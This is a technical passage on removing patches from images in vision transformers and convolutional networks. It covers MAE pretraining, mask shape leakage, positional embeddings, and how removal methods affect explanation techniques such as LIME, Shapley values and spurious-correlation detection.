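Some vision transformers see partial images from the beginning. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced a method of *pretraining*, meaning training on a general task before the network learns the task it is for. Their masked autoencoder, or MAE, learns to fill in missing parts of photographs:

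1. Turn every patch into a token and add its positional embedding.
2. Shuffle the tokens and delete 75% of them, leaving 49 of 196.
3. Run the *encoder*, an ordinary ViT, on the remaining tokens.
4. Insert a *mask token*, one learned vector shared by all missing patches, at every empty place, and add the positional embeddings again.
5. Run a small second transformer, the *decoder*, on the full set, and have it predict the pixels of the missing patches.

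The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. After pretraining, the researcher discards the decoder, usually fine-tunes the encoder on a labelled dataset, and then uses it on full images.

Up to the third step, this is the same as the token dropping recipe described earlier. During pretraining, an MAE encoder never processes more than 49 patches at once, a quarter of the image, yet it also works well on full images. He's team froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, a test known as *linear probing*, and a ViT-Large reached 73.5% on ImageNet. A network's outputs can therefore remain useful after a fourfold change in the number of tokens, at least when the number increases.

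The team also tried giving the encoder mask tokens in place of the missing patches:

| Input to the encoder during pretraining | Linear probing (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patches and mask tokens | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Visible patches only | 73.5 | 84.9 |

He and colleagues attribute the poor result for mask tokens to a gap between pretraining and use. Mask tokens made up three quarters of that encoder's input during pretraining, but the full images it processed afterward contained none. *Bootstrapped Masked Autoencoders for Vision BERT Pretraining* (2022) gives the same reason for leaving mask tokens out of the encoder in a related method, which also processes only visible patches.

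Networks get used to the way missing parts of images were marked during training, so it is worth finding out what kind of images a model was trained on before choosing how to remove patches from its input. The table sorts some models by how they were trained before any fine-tuning on full images.

| What the network received in training | Examples | Most familiar way to remove a patch |
|---|---|---|
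| Visible patches only | MAE and its bootstrapped relative | Token dropping |
| Mask tokens in place of hidden patches | BEiT, the MAE variant with mask tokens | The same mask token |
| Every patch, some with erased pixels | DeiT | The filler used in training |
| Every patch, intact | Jain's standard ViT-S | None |

BEiT pretraining also hides patches and makes the network predict them. An MAE trains 3.5 times faster than BEiT per pass through the data, which He and colleagues attribute to its encoder not processing mask tokens. Jain's ViT-S belongs in the last row because its only augmentations, cropping and flipping, leave no holes in an image.

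### Whether fine-tuning erases the familiarity

Almost everyone who uses an MAE as a classifier fine-tunes it on full images first, which may undo some of what it learned from partial ones. There seems to be no published measurement of how much survives. In the table on mask tokens, the two encoders' accuracy differed by 13.9 percentage points before fine-tuning and by only 0.7 afterwards, so training on full images had evidently adapted the mask-token encoder to an input it had previously handled badly. Training strong enough to do that could also weaken a network's ability to handle partial images, but He's team measured accuracy only on full images, so the table can't show whether it does.

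To test directly whether MAE pretraining is enough to prepare a model for missing patches, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of an MAE encoder on full images and another on images with random patches missing. The researcher would then remove patches at several rates and measure how closely each copy's predictions match the first copy's predictions on full images. If the two copies matched them about equally well at each rate, the pretraining would have been enough.

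Another option is to fine-tune less of the network. He's team kept most of the 24 blocks of a ViT-Large frozen and trained only the last few. Accuracy was 81.0% with one trained block, and with four or six it was close to the 84.9% reached by full fine-tuning. Even with six trained blocks, the other 18 keep the weights they learned from partial images, including the first block, where dropping tokens begins to disturb the attention. This could preserve much of the model's familiarity with partial images with little loss of accuracy, although the last blocks and the classifier would still be fine-tuned on full images alone.

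Even an MAE that retains everything it learned in pretraining has been trained mostly on images with scattered patches missing. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" reports that removing 75% of the image in large blocks instead of random patches made reconstruction harder and lowered linear probing accuracy from 73.5% to 63.9%. A block leaves the network with no nearby patches to extrapolate from. Removing an object creates the same kind of hole, so a model that handles randomly missing patches well may not handle missing objects well.

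### Convolutional networks and grey patches

Training on incomplete images also helps convolutional networks, even though they can't drop the missing areas. Some common augmentations, such as rotating or shifting a picture, expose corners or strips that the software has to fill, often with grey. The augmented ResNet-50 that Balasubramanian and Feizi tested had trained on such images. Its large advantage over the plain version, described earlier, appeared with black patches, so the benefit isn't limited to the exact colour seen in training.

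Balasubramanian and Feizi also argue that augmentation is not enough to stop a network from relying on the shape of the masked area. A network can learn that grey contains no information about the object and still recognize a bird from the outline of the grey area.

### What a surrogate can get wrong

A conclusion about a retrained surrogate might not hold for the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of ROAR, and Jain's team gives it as the main reason to avoid retraining. The problem is worst for ROAR, which trains a new network from random weights. Covert's surrogate is much closer to the original, because it starts from the original's weights and learns to match its outputs, but it may still compute those outputs differently.

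Hooker's own demonstration shows how retraining can hide what a model relies on. The team fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, then removed features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until only the four informative features were left. The team takes this as evidence that retraining gives the correct answer.

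Yet changing a feature with zero weight can't change a linear model's output, so the original model must have been using some of the 12. The team had constructed the data so that all 16 features shared a strong source of noise, and the original model probably used features that contained only noise to subtract it from the others. The retrained model could do without them. Retraining therefore showed which features a model needs, but someone debugging the original would have wanted to know which ones it used.

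The other drawback is that a network trained on partial images may infer the missing content from its surroundings. He's team showed that an MAE can produce plausible reconstructions of photographs from 39 of their 196 patches. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes the encoder as using the visible patches to estimate the information they share with the hidden ones. If a researcher removes a dog's snout, such a network may respond almost as if the snout were still there, because the ears and paws make a snout very likely. The test would then understate how much the original model relies on snouts. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same objection to filling holes with a generative model, which might restore the snout.

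Better training would not fix this, because the surrogate's target includes inference about the hidden patches. Suppose a classifier recognizes dogs perfectly from the patches that show them and ignores leads. In the dataset, 90% of the photographs with a lead contain a dog, compared with 20% of those without a lead. If the patches where the dog would be are hidden, the expected full-image prediction is 0.9 when a lead is visible and 0.2 when it is not. A perfect surrogate therefore responds strongly to a feature that the original model ignores, and an explanation based on the surrogate would attribute part of the "dog" prediction to the lead.

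Whether that is an error depends on the question. If the question is how much the visible patches reveal about the model's full prediction, 0.9 and 0.2 are correct. To find out whether the model uses leads, one should run the original network with dropped tokens, keep the removal rate moderate, and accept some distortion from the unfamiliar input. If the original and the surrogate agree, neither the unfamiliar input nor inference from context is likely to have changed the result much. If only the surrogate responds to the lead, the likely reason is inference from context.

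Tuning also takes time and data. Covert's team trained each surrogate for 50 passes through the dataset, twice as many as for the classifier. A less demanding correction recalibrates the network's outputs without retraining it.

Anyone building a new classifier can avoid needing a surrogate by hiding random patches during ordinary training. Covert's team did this on ImageNette, and the resulting model gave the true class an average probability of 0.957 as random patches were removed, about the same as the surrogate's 0.951. The researcher can then test the same network that people will use. It may still guess "dog" from a lead when the dog is hidden, but that guess shows how the model under study behaves.

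## What the positions of the remaining patches reveal

Token dropping deletes the pixels of a removed region, but the remaining tokens still reveal its location. Each one carries the position of its patch, so the positions without a token are the removed ones. If a researcher drops the sunglasses from a portrait, the hole is wide, short and at eye level, which may be enough to suggest sunglasses. *Mask shape leakage* is information about the removed object that the outline or position of the hole reveals.

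The leak can make an object look less important than it is. If a model still predicts "sunglasses" after the patches showing the glasses are dropped, the researcher may conclude that it relied on the face or the background, when it inferred the answer from the hole those patches left.

### Colour disappears but shape does not

Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens would make a transformer "completely insensitive" to both the fill colour and the shape of the mask. They are right about colour, because no filler enters the network, but the architecture doesn't support the claim about shape. The prediction is a function $f(x_K, K)$, where $K$ is the set of positions of the kept patches and $x_K$ is their content. Changing the pixels under the mask changes neither input, but changing the mask's outline changes $K$.

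No removal method could make predictions fully independent of $K$, since a network that receives different patches should sometimes give a different answer. The real question is whether the hole counts as evidence for a class on top of the visible patches. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$p(y \mid x_K, K) \;\propto\; p(y)\; p(K \mid y)\; p(x_K \mid y, K)$$

The last factor is the evidence from the visible patches. The factor $p(K \mid y)$, which is how often class $y$ produces this particular hole, leaks information about the class. Suppose a picture contains either sunglasses or a pizza, both equally likely, and the visible patches fit both equally well. If 90% of sunglasses and 10% of pizzas leave a wide, low hole, a network that has learned these frequencies can be 90% confident in "sunglasses" without any pixel to support it. If the researcher removes patches at random, each hole is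 equally likely for every class, and $p(K \mid y)$ cancels.

The patch grid makes the outline of a removed object coarser. With 16-pixel patches, sunglasses that span pixels 52 to 171 horizontally and 90 to 129 vertically touch a block 8 patches wide and 4 high. Removing that block leaves a plain rectangular hole, without the round lenses or the gap for the nose. An obelisk that spans pixels 90 to 129 horizontally and 20 to 199 vertically leaves a hole 4 patches wide and 12 high, which still matches the shape of an obelisk fairly well.

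### What retrained networks learn from holes

Whether a network uses the leak probably depends on its training. A network trained on complete images could not have learned to associate holes with classes, and neither could a surrogate trained with random patches missing. A network retrained as in ROAR could, because the holes in its training images differ from class to class.

Covert and colleagues ran into this when they tested ViT Shapley, their method for scoring how much each patch contributes to a prediction. They deleted the highest-scoring patches from ImageNette images and measured how fast accuracy fell. A good ranking should make it fall quickly. They repeated the test with four networks as judges and compared ViT Shapley with rival methods:

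| Network that classified the images | Holes in its training images | Ranking with the fastest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of the original classifier | Random patches | ViT Shapley |
| Separately trained network | Random patches | ViT Shapley |
| Network retrained as in ROAR | Top-ranked patches | Several rival methods |
| The same, without positional embeddings | Top-ranked patches | ViT Shapley, for small numbers of deleted patches |

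Covert's team thinks the reversal in the third row probably occurs because the pattern of deleted patches contains spatial information. An accurate ranking deletes the object and little else, so the hole has the object's shape and the retrained network can learn to recognize it. The ragged hole left by a poor ranking provides little information about the object. ROAR can therefore give a method a worse score because it is accurate.

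The last row supports this explanation. Without positional embeddings, the network receives the same visible patches but no direct information about where the hole is, and ViT Shapley moves back into first place. Hole size can't explain the reversal, because ROAR deletes the same share of patches from every image. The evidence is limited, though, because removing the embeddings also changes how the network recognizes everything else, and the team reports ViT Shapley's recovery only for small numbers of deleted patches.

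This experiment shows what a network can learn from the positions of missing patches, but a frozen model hasn't been trained to do this. It does use the positions of the patches it receives. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four vision transformers and found around 20 internal features in each that encode a patch's row or column. In the three models with a classifier, they moved these features between patches of the same image without changing the pixels. This reduced accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than exchanging the features with those of the same patch in another image. In one case, the prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. A frozen classifier therefore depends on how the visible patches are arranged, but this doesn't show that it can recognize an object from the outline left by missing patches.

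### The broken-mask control

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed a test of shape leakage that needs no retraining. They took images that a network classified correctly, hid the object with a mask that exactly matched its outline, and measured accuracy. Then they cut the mask into four quarters of 112×112 pixels, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and measured accuracy again. Both masks cover the same area, but only the first shows the object's outline.

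Their argument is easier to check with symbols. Let $c$ be the accuracy lost because the mask hides content, $q_m$ the accuracy lost because of the fill colour of removal method $m$, and $h_m$ the accuracy that the object's outline restores. Since the network starts with every image correct,

$$A_{\text{object}} = 1 - c_{\text{object}} - q_m + h_m, \qquad A_{\text{broken}} = 1 - c_{\text{broken}} - q_m$$

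$$A_{\text{broken}} - A_{\text{object}} = (c_{\text{object}} - c_{\text{broken}}) - h_m$$

The term in brackets isn't zero, because the broken mask leaves much of the object in view. But it is the same for every removal method, since all use the same masks on the same images. The method with the larger difference therefore benefits less from the outline.

On a ResNet-50, they compared black and grey filling with layer masking, their own removal method for convolutional networks. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the object hidden and the highest with the broken mask, so the outline helped it least. The classes behaved very differently:

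- With sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less under black or grey filling than under layer masking. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey, so the filled hole resembles the object it hides.
- With some classes, such as T-shirts, the difference could even be negative. The network did better with the object hidden than with an equal area missing elsewhere.
- With some birds, the filled hole pointed to the wrong class. The network often took a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee eater for a kite or a vulture.

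The sunglasses would lead a researcher to overestimate how much the network relies on the rest of the picture, and the birds would lead them to underestimate it.

Training with grey-filled augmentations didn't fix the problem. The augmented ResNet-50 was at least about as accurate on average with filled holes as with layer masking, but for sunglasses and megaliths its accuracy still fell less with filled holes than with layer masking. The outline hardly mattered for pizzas and crates, because the object fills most of the picture and its mask has almost no distinctive shape.

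The class results also expose a weakness in the argument. The equations assume that the fill colour reduces accuracy equally under both masks, but a black shape like sunglasses is not equivalent to four black fragments in the corners. The colour's effect depends on the outline, so $h_m$ partly measures how much the filled hole looks like the object. Token dropping removes that resemblance, which is a good reason to expect a smaller leak from it. The control also only ranks methods, because subtracting one method's difference from another's cancels the bracket and leaves the gap between their values of $h_m$. Even the better method could have a value well above zero.

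### Running the control with dropped tokens

Balasubramanian and Feizi report the control only for convolutional networks, so it does not test their claim about transformers. Adapting it to a ViT with 224×224 images is simple, because 112 pixels are exactly seven patches:

1. Mark every patch that the object's mask touches on the 14×14 grid.
2. Drop the marked patches and measure accuracy on images that the model classifies correctly when intact.
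3. Move each mark from row $r$ and column $c$ to row $(r+7) \bmod 14$ and column $(c+7) \bmod 14$. Drop those patches instead and measure again.
4. Repeat both measurements on the same network with the same patches painted black.

The object mask and the broken mask remove the same number of tokens, so sequence length can't explain the difference in accuracy. In step 4, the black area should cover whole patches rather than follow the original fine outline. Otherwise, token dropping would appear to reduce the leak when the reduction came from the coarse grid.

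Some images have to be excluded. If an object lies entirely within one quarter of the picture, its mask moves to the opposite corner in one piece and keeps its outline. The mask breaks into four pieces only if it crosses both the horizontal and the vertical midline. Objects that fill more than half of the image are also a problem, because the broken mask then has to cover part of the object again.

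A second test could measure the leak directly by applying the sunglasses-shaped holes to photographs without sunglasses and checking whether the probability of "sunglasses" rises more than it does with the broken versions of the holes. Neither version hides any sunglasses, so over many photographs the difference should mostly reflect the outline. Some photographs should be portraits, since a wide hole may suggest sunglasses only when there is a face around it. If the probability didn't rise, Balasubramanian and Feizi's claim would hold in practice for that model, even though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

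### Hiding the outline

The simplest remedy is to drop a larger region with a shape that reveals less about the object, such as a rectangle. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that this may also hide things that should stay visible. A rectangle around the sunglasses may cover the nose or ears, whose influence the researcher might want to measure separately. They add that a rectangle might itself suggest a class such as "box" or "crate".

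A rectangle still reveals the object's proportions. Hiding those requires something like a square, which covers many extra patches when the object is long. The sunglasses above touch 32 patches, and a square that covers them has 64. The obelisk touches 48, and its square has 144 of the image's 196 patches.

Dropping extra patches at random hides the hole left by a removed object only if most of the other patches are dropped too. Suppose a researcher drops the 32 patches covering the sunglasses, which form an 8×4 block, and half of the other 164. Random dropping at that rate would empty a given 8×4 block with probability $0.5^{32}$, or about one in four billion, so the hole still stands out. At a rate of 90%, the probability is 3.4%. An 8×4 block fits on the grid in 77 positions, so two or three would be empty by chance in an average image, and the real hole would no longer be unusual. But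 the model would have only about 16 patches from which to classify the image.

The researcher could also drop a second region as a decoy, shaped like an object from another class, so that the outlines suggest two answers. This may require dropping fewer extra patches. With any disguise, the researcher must drop the same extra patches from the comparison image that keeps the object. Otherwise the effect of losing them counts towards the object's importance.

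Removing the positions themselves would seem to solve the problem at its source, but a finished model can't cope without them. Mannes and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy with every patch present and the positional signal either removed or shuffled between patches:

| Accuracy (%) | Type of position | Intact | Removed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | Learned | 81.2 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
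| DeiT-III ViT-B | Learned | 84.6 | 23.5 | 32.1 |
| Rotary ViT-B | Rotary | 84.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
| Rotary ViT-S | Rotary | 81.3 | 24.0 | 20.8 |

*The shuffled results for the rotary models are averages of two runs.*

No content is missing here, so the whole drop comes from the loss of position. That drop is far too large for a test meant to measure the effect of one missing object.

A network trained without positional embeddings from the start avoids this problem. *DropPos* (2023) cites a result by Chen and colleagues that a vision transformer can classify well without them. Such a network can be used to evaluate explanations, as in Covert's test, but because it is a different model, it reveals little about the one someone wants to debug.

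The network can also still detect how many patches are missing. Renormalization gives the class token a larger share of its own attention as more patches are dropped, and the network can learn to use that difference. This doesn't matter in ROAR, where every image loses the same number of patches, but it does when the dropped patches cover objects of different sizes.

### Recovering positions from content

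A network without positional embeddings may also be able to reconstruct the layout from the content of the patches. Sky tends to be at the top, and a dog's ear belongs near its head. If the network can put the visible patches back in their places, it can also work out where patches are missing.

*DropPos* is a pretraining method that teaches this skill. It hides 75% of an image's patches, removes the positions of 75% of the visible ones, and trains a ViT-Base to say which of the 196 places each of those patches came from. The remaining visible patches keep their positions and serve as anchors. The trained network was then tested with only 5% of the visible patches as anchors, where a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time:

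| Patches missing | Positions recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3 |
| 25% | 91.1 |
| 50% | 89.1 |
| 75% | 40.2 |

The last row has 49 visible patches, but only two or three of them have known positions. Most objects cover much less than three quarters of an image, so the upper rows are closer to an ordinary removal test.

The result depends heavily on training. A version pretrained only on whole images recovered 98.3% of the positions when given whole images but only 4.2% when 75% of the patches were missing.

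Networks trained for other purposes can recover positions too. With 75% of the position embeddings hidden, a simple classifier on top of a frozen masked autoencoder identified 63.1% of the positions. This rose to 82.5% after the autoencoder was fine-tuned to classify images, which suggests that learning to classify encourages a network to infer positions.

These figures probably overstate the risk for networks with no positional embeddings, because every test of *DropPos* let some patches keep their positions as anchors. The missing patches were also chosen at random, whereas dropping an object may leave mainly background, and two patches of blue sky are interchangeable. Covert's result also suggests a smaller risk, because removing the embeddings should not have changed the ranking of the explanation methods if the network without them had fully reconstructed the layout. Removing positions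 therefore seems to weaken the leak considerably, but it can't guarantee that none is left.

### Learned and rotary positions around a hole

The effect of dropping patches on the remaining tokens should depend on the type of positional embedding. A learned embedding is added to each token before the first layer, so dropping neighbouring tokens doesn't change it. In the supervised ViT-B, Mannes and colleagues could recover the exact position of nearly every patch from its token after two blocks.

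Rotary embeddings work through pairs of tokens. For one pair of numbers in the query and key, with $R(\alpha)$ a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ and $p_i$ the row of patch $i$, the attention score is

$$\big(R(\theta p_i)\,q_i\big)\cdot\big(R(\theta p_j)\,k_j\big) = q_i \cdot R\big(\theta (p_j - p_i)\big)\,k_j$$

Only the distance $p_j - p_i$ remains in the score. Other pairs of numbers do the same for columns. Dropping other patches therefore doesn't change the first-layer score between two kept patches. But the network has to infer each patch's absolute position from something else.

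A token reveals its patch's position mostly at the border of the image. Mannes's team trained simple classifiers to read a patch's row or column from its token after four of the 12 blocks. In four models with rotary position embeddings, the classifiers were right for 95–100% of the patches at the edge but only 14–56% of those in the centre, compared with 7% for guessing. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours on its left, which sets it apart from the others.

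The class token and registers are another possible source, because they receive no rotation and so act as fixed reference points. When the team stopped the patches from attending to them, accuracy at the edge was still 72–91%. Accuracy at the centre fell, and the three models with a classifier lost between 1.8 and 9.5 points of ImageNet accuracy. These losses are another reason to keep the class token and registers when dropping patches.

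The team never removed any patches, so the consequences for token dropping can only be inferred. Patches along the edge of a hole lack neighbours on one side, just like patches at the image border, and a rotary model might partly encode them as border patches. Tokens around the hole would then carry a distorted position as well as some information about the hole's outline. Removing background patches first could cause a different problem, because it often deletes the 52 patches in the outermost ring of the grid, whose positions a rotary model represents most accurately.

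A researcher could test this with the same row and column classifiers by dropping the patches that cover an object in the middle of the image and checking whether the predicted positions of the neighbouring patches shift towards the border. In a model with learned embeddings, the predictions from the early blocks should barely change.

Positions are also easier to erase partway through the network in models with learned embeddings than in rotary models, which apply their rotations again in every block. After the team deleted the positional features of the supervised ViT-B at the third block, the similarity between tokens no longer followed their distance on the grid in any later block. Accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 24.9% without any embeddings. The deletion was incomplete, however, because a classifier could still read the exact position of 67% of the patches at that block. When the team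 switched off a rotary model's rotations in the first six blocks and back on in the last six, 50–71% of the lost spatial structure had returned by the final block. Hiding the outline from a rotary model would therefore require switching off the rotations in every block, which lowers accuracy as shown above.

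## Using token dropping to explain predictions and test reliance on a concept

Many methods for explaining a prediction remove different sets of patches from an image and use the changes in the output to score each patch. Researchers often check these scores by removing patches again, so a flawed removal method can make both the explanation and the check unreliable. Researchers can also use token dropping for narrower tests, such as checking whether a model's output still includes an object after its patches are dropped, or whether a single unit in the network depends on a dog's snout.

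### How LIME scores patches

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a common method of this kind. For a ViT with 196 patches, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full image and note the predicted class.
2. Switch each patch on or off at random, and drop the tokens of the patches that are off.
3. Run the model on the remaining tokens and record the *logit* of the class from step 1, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.
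4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with new random patterns.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the pattern, and use its weight for each patch as the patch's score.

On a convolutional network, step 2 paints the patches instead. Let $z_{ki}$ be 1 if patch $i$ is on in run $k$ and 0 if it is off, and let $\ell_k$ be the recorded logit. The last step finds the weights $\beta$ that minimize

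$$\sum_k \Big(\ell_k - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2$$

The second term makes this a *ridge regression*. It penalizes large weights, which stops the fit from chasing noise.

For example, suppose an image has only two patches that matter, an ear and a snout. The logit for "dog" is 1 with neither, 2 with the ear, 4 with the snout and 5 with both. Ignoring the penalty, the ear's weight is 1 and the snout's is 3. Now suppose either patch alone is enough, so the logit is 1 with neither and 4 with one or both. Each patch adds 3 when the other is absent and nothing when the other is present, so each gets a weight of 1.5.

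The filler does harm when its effect on the logit depends on the pattern of painted patches, such as a scatter of black squares that resembles a crossword. If it lowered the logit by the same amount for every painted patch, all the weights would rise by that amount and their ranking would stay the same. A linear model can't represent pattern-dependent effects, so they act as noise. With 1,000 patterns and an even chance of painting each patch, a weight's standard error is roughly 0.07 times the size of that noise. If the network's output has also stopped depending much on the visible patches, the true weights are small and the noise can easily reorder them.

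Dropping tokens removes the filler, but models may still handle images poorly when too much is missing, as discussed earlier. If each token is equally likely to be kept or dropped, a typical LIME sample leaves out about half the image, well beyond the quarter that untuned models handled well in the tests by Covert and colleagues. LIME scores therefore describe a model's behavior on half-empty images, which may differ from its behavior on the full image.

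### Explanations that depend on the fill colour

Jain and colleagues used LIME, with 1,000 random patterns per image, as a case study to test whether a ResNet-50's explanations depend on the colour of the missing patches. They tried the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of $k$ highest-scoring patches and averaged it over 10,000 images.

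The ResNet's explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones, so using white instead of black filler changed nearly everything about which patches seemed important. Random rankings also agree somewhat, and they agree more as $k$ grows. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05, and two random sets of 98 have about 0.33.

The ViT-S with dropped tokens had perfect agreement by construction, as Jain's team points out, because no fill colour enters the network and changing it therefore can't change the explanation. A useless method that always gave the top left patch the highest score would be just as consistent. Dropping tokens usefully removes an arbitrary choice, but the perfect agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are correct.

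Even this agreement requires using the same random patterns for every colour. Running LIME twice on the same image, with different random patterns each time, would be a more demanding test of the ViT because the two rankings could differ. It would also show whether 1,000 patterns are enough.

### The top-k ablation test

To check whether the explanations reflect what the models use, Jain's team turned to the *top-k ablation test*. It removes the $k$ patches that an explanation ranks highest and measures how often the prediction changes. A good explanation should change predictions after only a few removals. The team tested four explanations on each network:

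- the network's own LIME explanation
- the LIME explanation of a network with the same architecture, trained from a different random start
- the LIME explanation of the other architecture
- a random ranking.

On the ResNet-50 with black patches, all four rankings changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the ResNet's own explanation did no better than a random one. On the ViT-S with dropped tokens, the ViT-S's own explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by its twin's. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

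The ResNet result has two possible causes. The explanations may be poor, because LIME made them with black patches, or the test may not separate good explanations from bad ones, because black patches change the prediction wherever they are. The test is clearly at least partly at fault. As described earlier, blacking out random patches hurts a plain ResNet-50 more than blacking out its most salient ones, and no ranking can do well in a test with that property.

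But the explanations were probably poor too. On the ViT, where the test does work, the ResNet's ranking did about as badly as a random one. Both networks recognize the same objects in the same photographs, so a good explanation of one should be at least somewhat useful for the other. The networks might rely on entirely different patches, but it seems more likely that the ranking is mostly noise.

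The team then repeated the test using networks trained on images with half the patches missing. The retrained ResNet's own explanation now beat the other three, while the results for the ViT hardly changed. LIME can therefore work on convolutional networks, and the ResNet's earlier problem was its response to black patches.

Two variations gave similar results. With superpixels instead of square patches, the explanations were again harder to tell apart on the ResNet than on the ViT. Random superpixels changed the ViT's predictions more than random patches did, probably because superpixels are larger. The learned soft masks described earlier, which come from a completely different method, also did no better than random on the ResNet.

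Jain's team adds that the explanations of the ViT and the retrained ResNet look more sensible to people because they highlight the foreground more. The team rightly doesn't treat this as proof, since an explanation of a model that recognizes cows by the grass should highlight the grass.

### Testing an explanation with the method that made it

The ViT's success in the top-k test is partly circular. LIME gives a high score to patches whose removal lowers the predicted class's logit, and the test then removes those patches and checks whether the prediction changes. If token dropping has a fault, it affects both steps. For instance, a patch of empty sky that serves as an attention sink may get a high score because dropping it disturbs the attention. Dropping it in the test disturbs the attention again, so the explanation passes.

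The comparison with a random ranking is the most vulnerable to this problem, because a random ranking doesn't take into account the effects of dropping tokens. The comparison with the twin's explanation is more informative. LIME produced both explanations in the same way, so neither has an obvious advantage from the removal method, yet the ViT-S's own explanation worked better on the ViT-S than the twin's did. This suggests that the scores reflect something specific to the network, although that could include how it responds to missing tokens. Running the test on the twin as well would show whether its explanation was simply the worse of the two.

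A researcher can reduce the circularity by testing with a different removal method or on a different network. If patches chosen by dropping tokens also change the prediction when they are blurred or replaced with pieces of other photographs, the result is unlikely to come from a fault that all these methods share. Disagreement between methods is less informative than agreement, because the second method may be worse.

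### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, score a patch by its average contribution over every possible set of other patches. If $v(S)$ is the probability of the class when only the patches in $S$ are visible, and $d$ is the number of patches, the score of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The weights give every set size the same influence, from the nearly empty image to the nearly full one. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the full image and its output on the empty one. In the example where either the ear or the snout is enough, the formula gives each patch a score of 1.5, which together make up the total logit rise of 3.

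An image with 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets, so nobody can compute the sum directly. ViT Shapley, by Covert and colleagues, uses a second vision transformer to estimate all 196 scores in one pass. They took $v(S)$ from a surrogate fine-tuned with attention masking, because the formula depends heavily on very sparse images. KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, needed roughly 120,000 classifier runs per image to match ViT Shapley's accuracy.

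The team compared the scores with those of other methods by adding patches to an empty image from most to least important (*insertion*) and removing them from a full image in the same order (*deletion*). They averaged the probability of the true class over the steps of each test. Better methods have a higher average for insertion and a lower one for deletion.

| | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
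|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

RISE averages over many random masks, much like LIME. LRP and GradCAM trace the output back through the network without removing any of the input. Leave-one-out removes one patch at a time and measures the change in the output.

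Insertion separates the methods poorly on ImageNette, where even a random order scores 0.951 because a few patches are enough to recognize the object. The deletion scores differ much more. These scores are subject to the same circularity, because the surrogate supplied the values for ViT Shapley and was also used to evaluate the results. Covert's team acknowledges that removal-based explanations are implicitly related to removal-based tests. However, ViT Shapley also came first in the accuracy test described earlier when the evaluation used a separately trained network.

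Leave-one-out did only slightly better than a random order at deletion on ImageNette, probably because images contain redundant evidence. In the example where either the ear or the snout is enough, removing just one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. But leave-one-out hardly changes the image, so its scores are the least likely to be distorted by unfamiliar inputs.

### Finding reliance on the background

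Researchers have also used leave-one-out with token dropping to look for *spurious correlations*, which are patterns that go with a label in the dataset without being part of what the label means, such as a watermark. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Solha Kang and colleagues drop each of an image's 196 tokens in turn. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's probability for the true class on the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without token $k$, the token's influence is

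$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then compare influence inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object. The average token spuriosity index (A-TSI) is the mean influence of the tokens outside the box divided by the mean influence of those inside. The maximum token spuriosity index (M-TSI) divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside. A value above 1 means that the tokens outside had more influence. The paper dates from 2025, and a later version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026.

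The team tested three models with the same ViT-B architecture. One had ordinary supervised training, and the other two were pretrained without labels, one with DINO and the other with MAE. The team excluded 11,221 ImageNet validation images in which the box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. The table gives averages over the 26,317 remaining images that all three models classified correctly.

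| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-TSI, all boxes | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| M-TSI, all boxes | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI, boxes of 1–40 tokens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| M-TSI, boxes of 121–160 tokens | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

DINO relied least on the area outside the box, even though all three models had classified these images correctly. How a network is trained therefore seems to affect what it relies on, even if its architecture stays the same.

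Individual images are more persuasive than the averages. In some photographs, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark rather than on the object. Among correctly classified images, the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average M-TSI values for every model, between 2.56 and 4.99. A ping-pong ball may fill only a single patch, and the table and players are much easier to see. The space bar differs because the area outside the box is mostly the rest of the keyboard, which is hardly a spurious cue.

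The team also fine-tuned three ViTs to classify breast masses on mammograms. In some images, the influential tokens lay outside the breast, for example on fatty tissue of the chest. These are selected cases, so they show that the method can reveal such problems but not how common they are.

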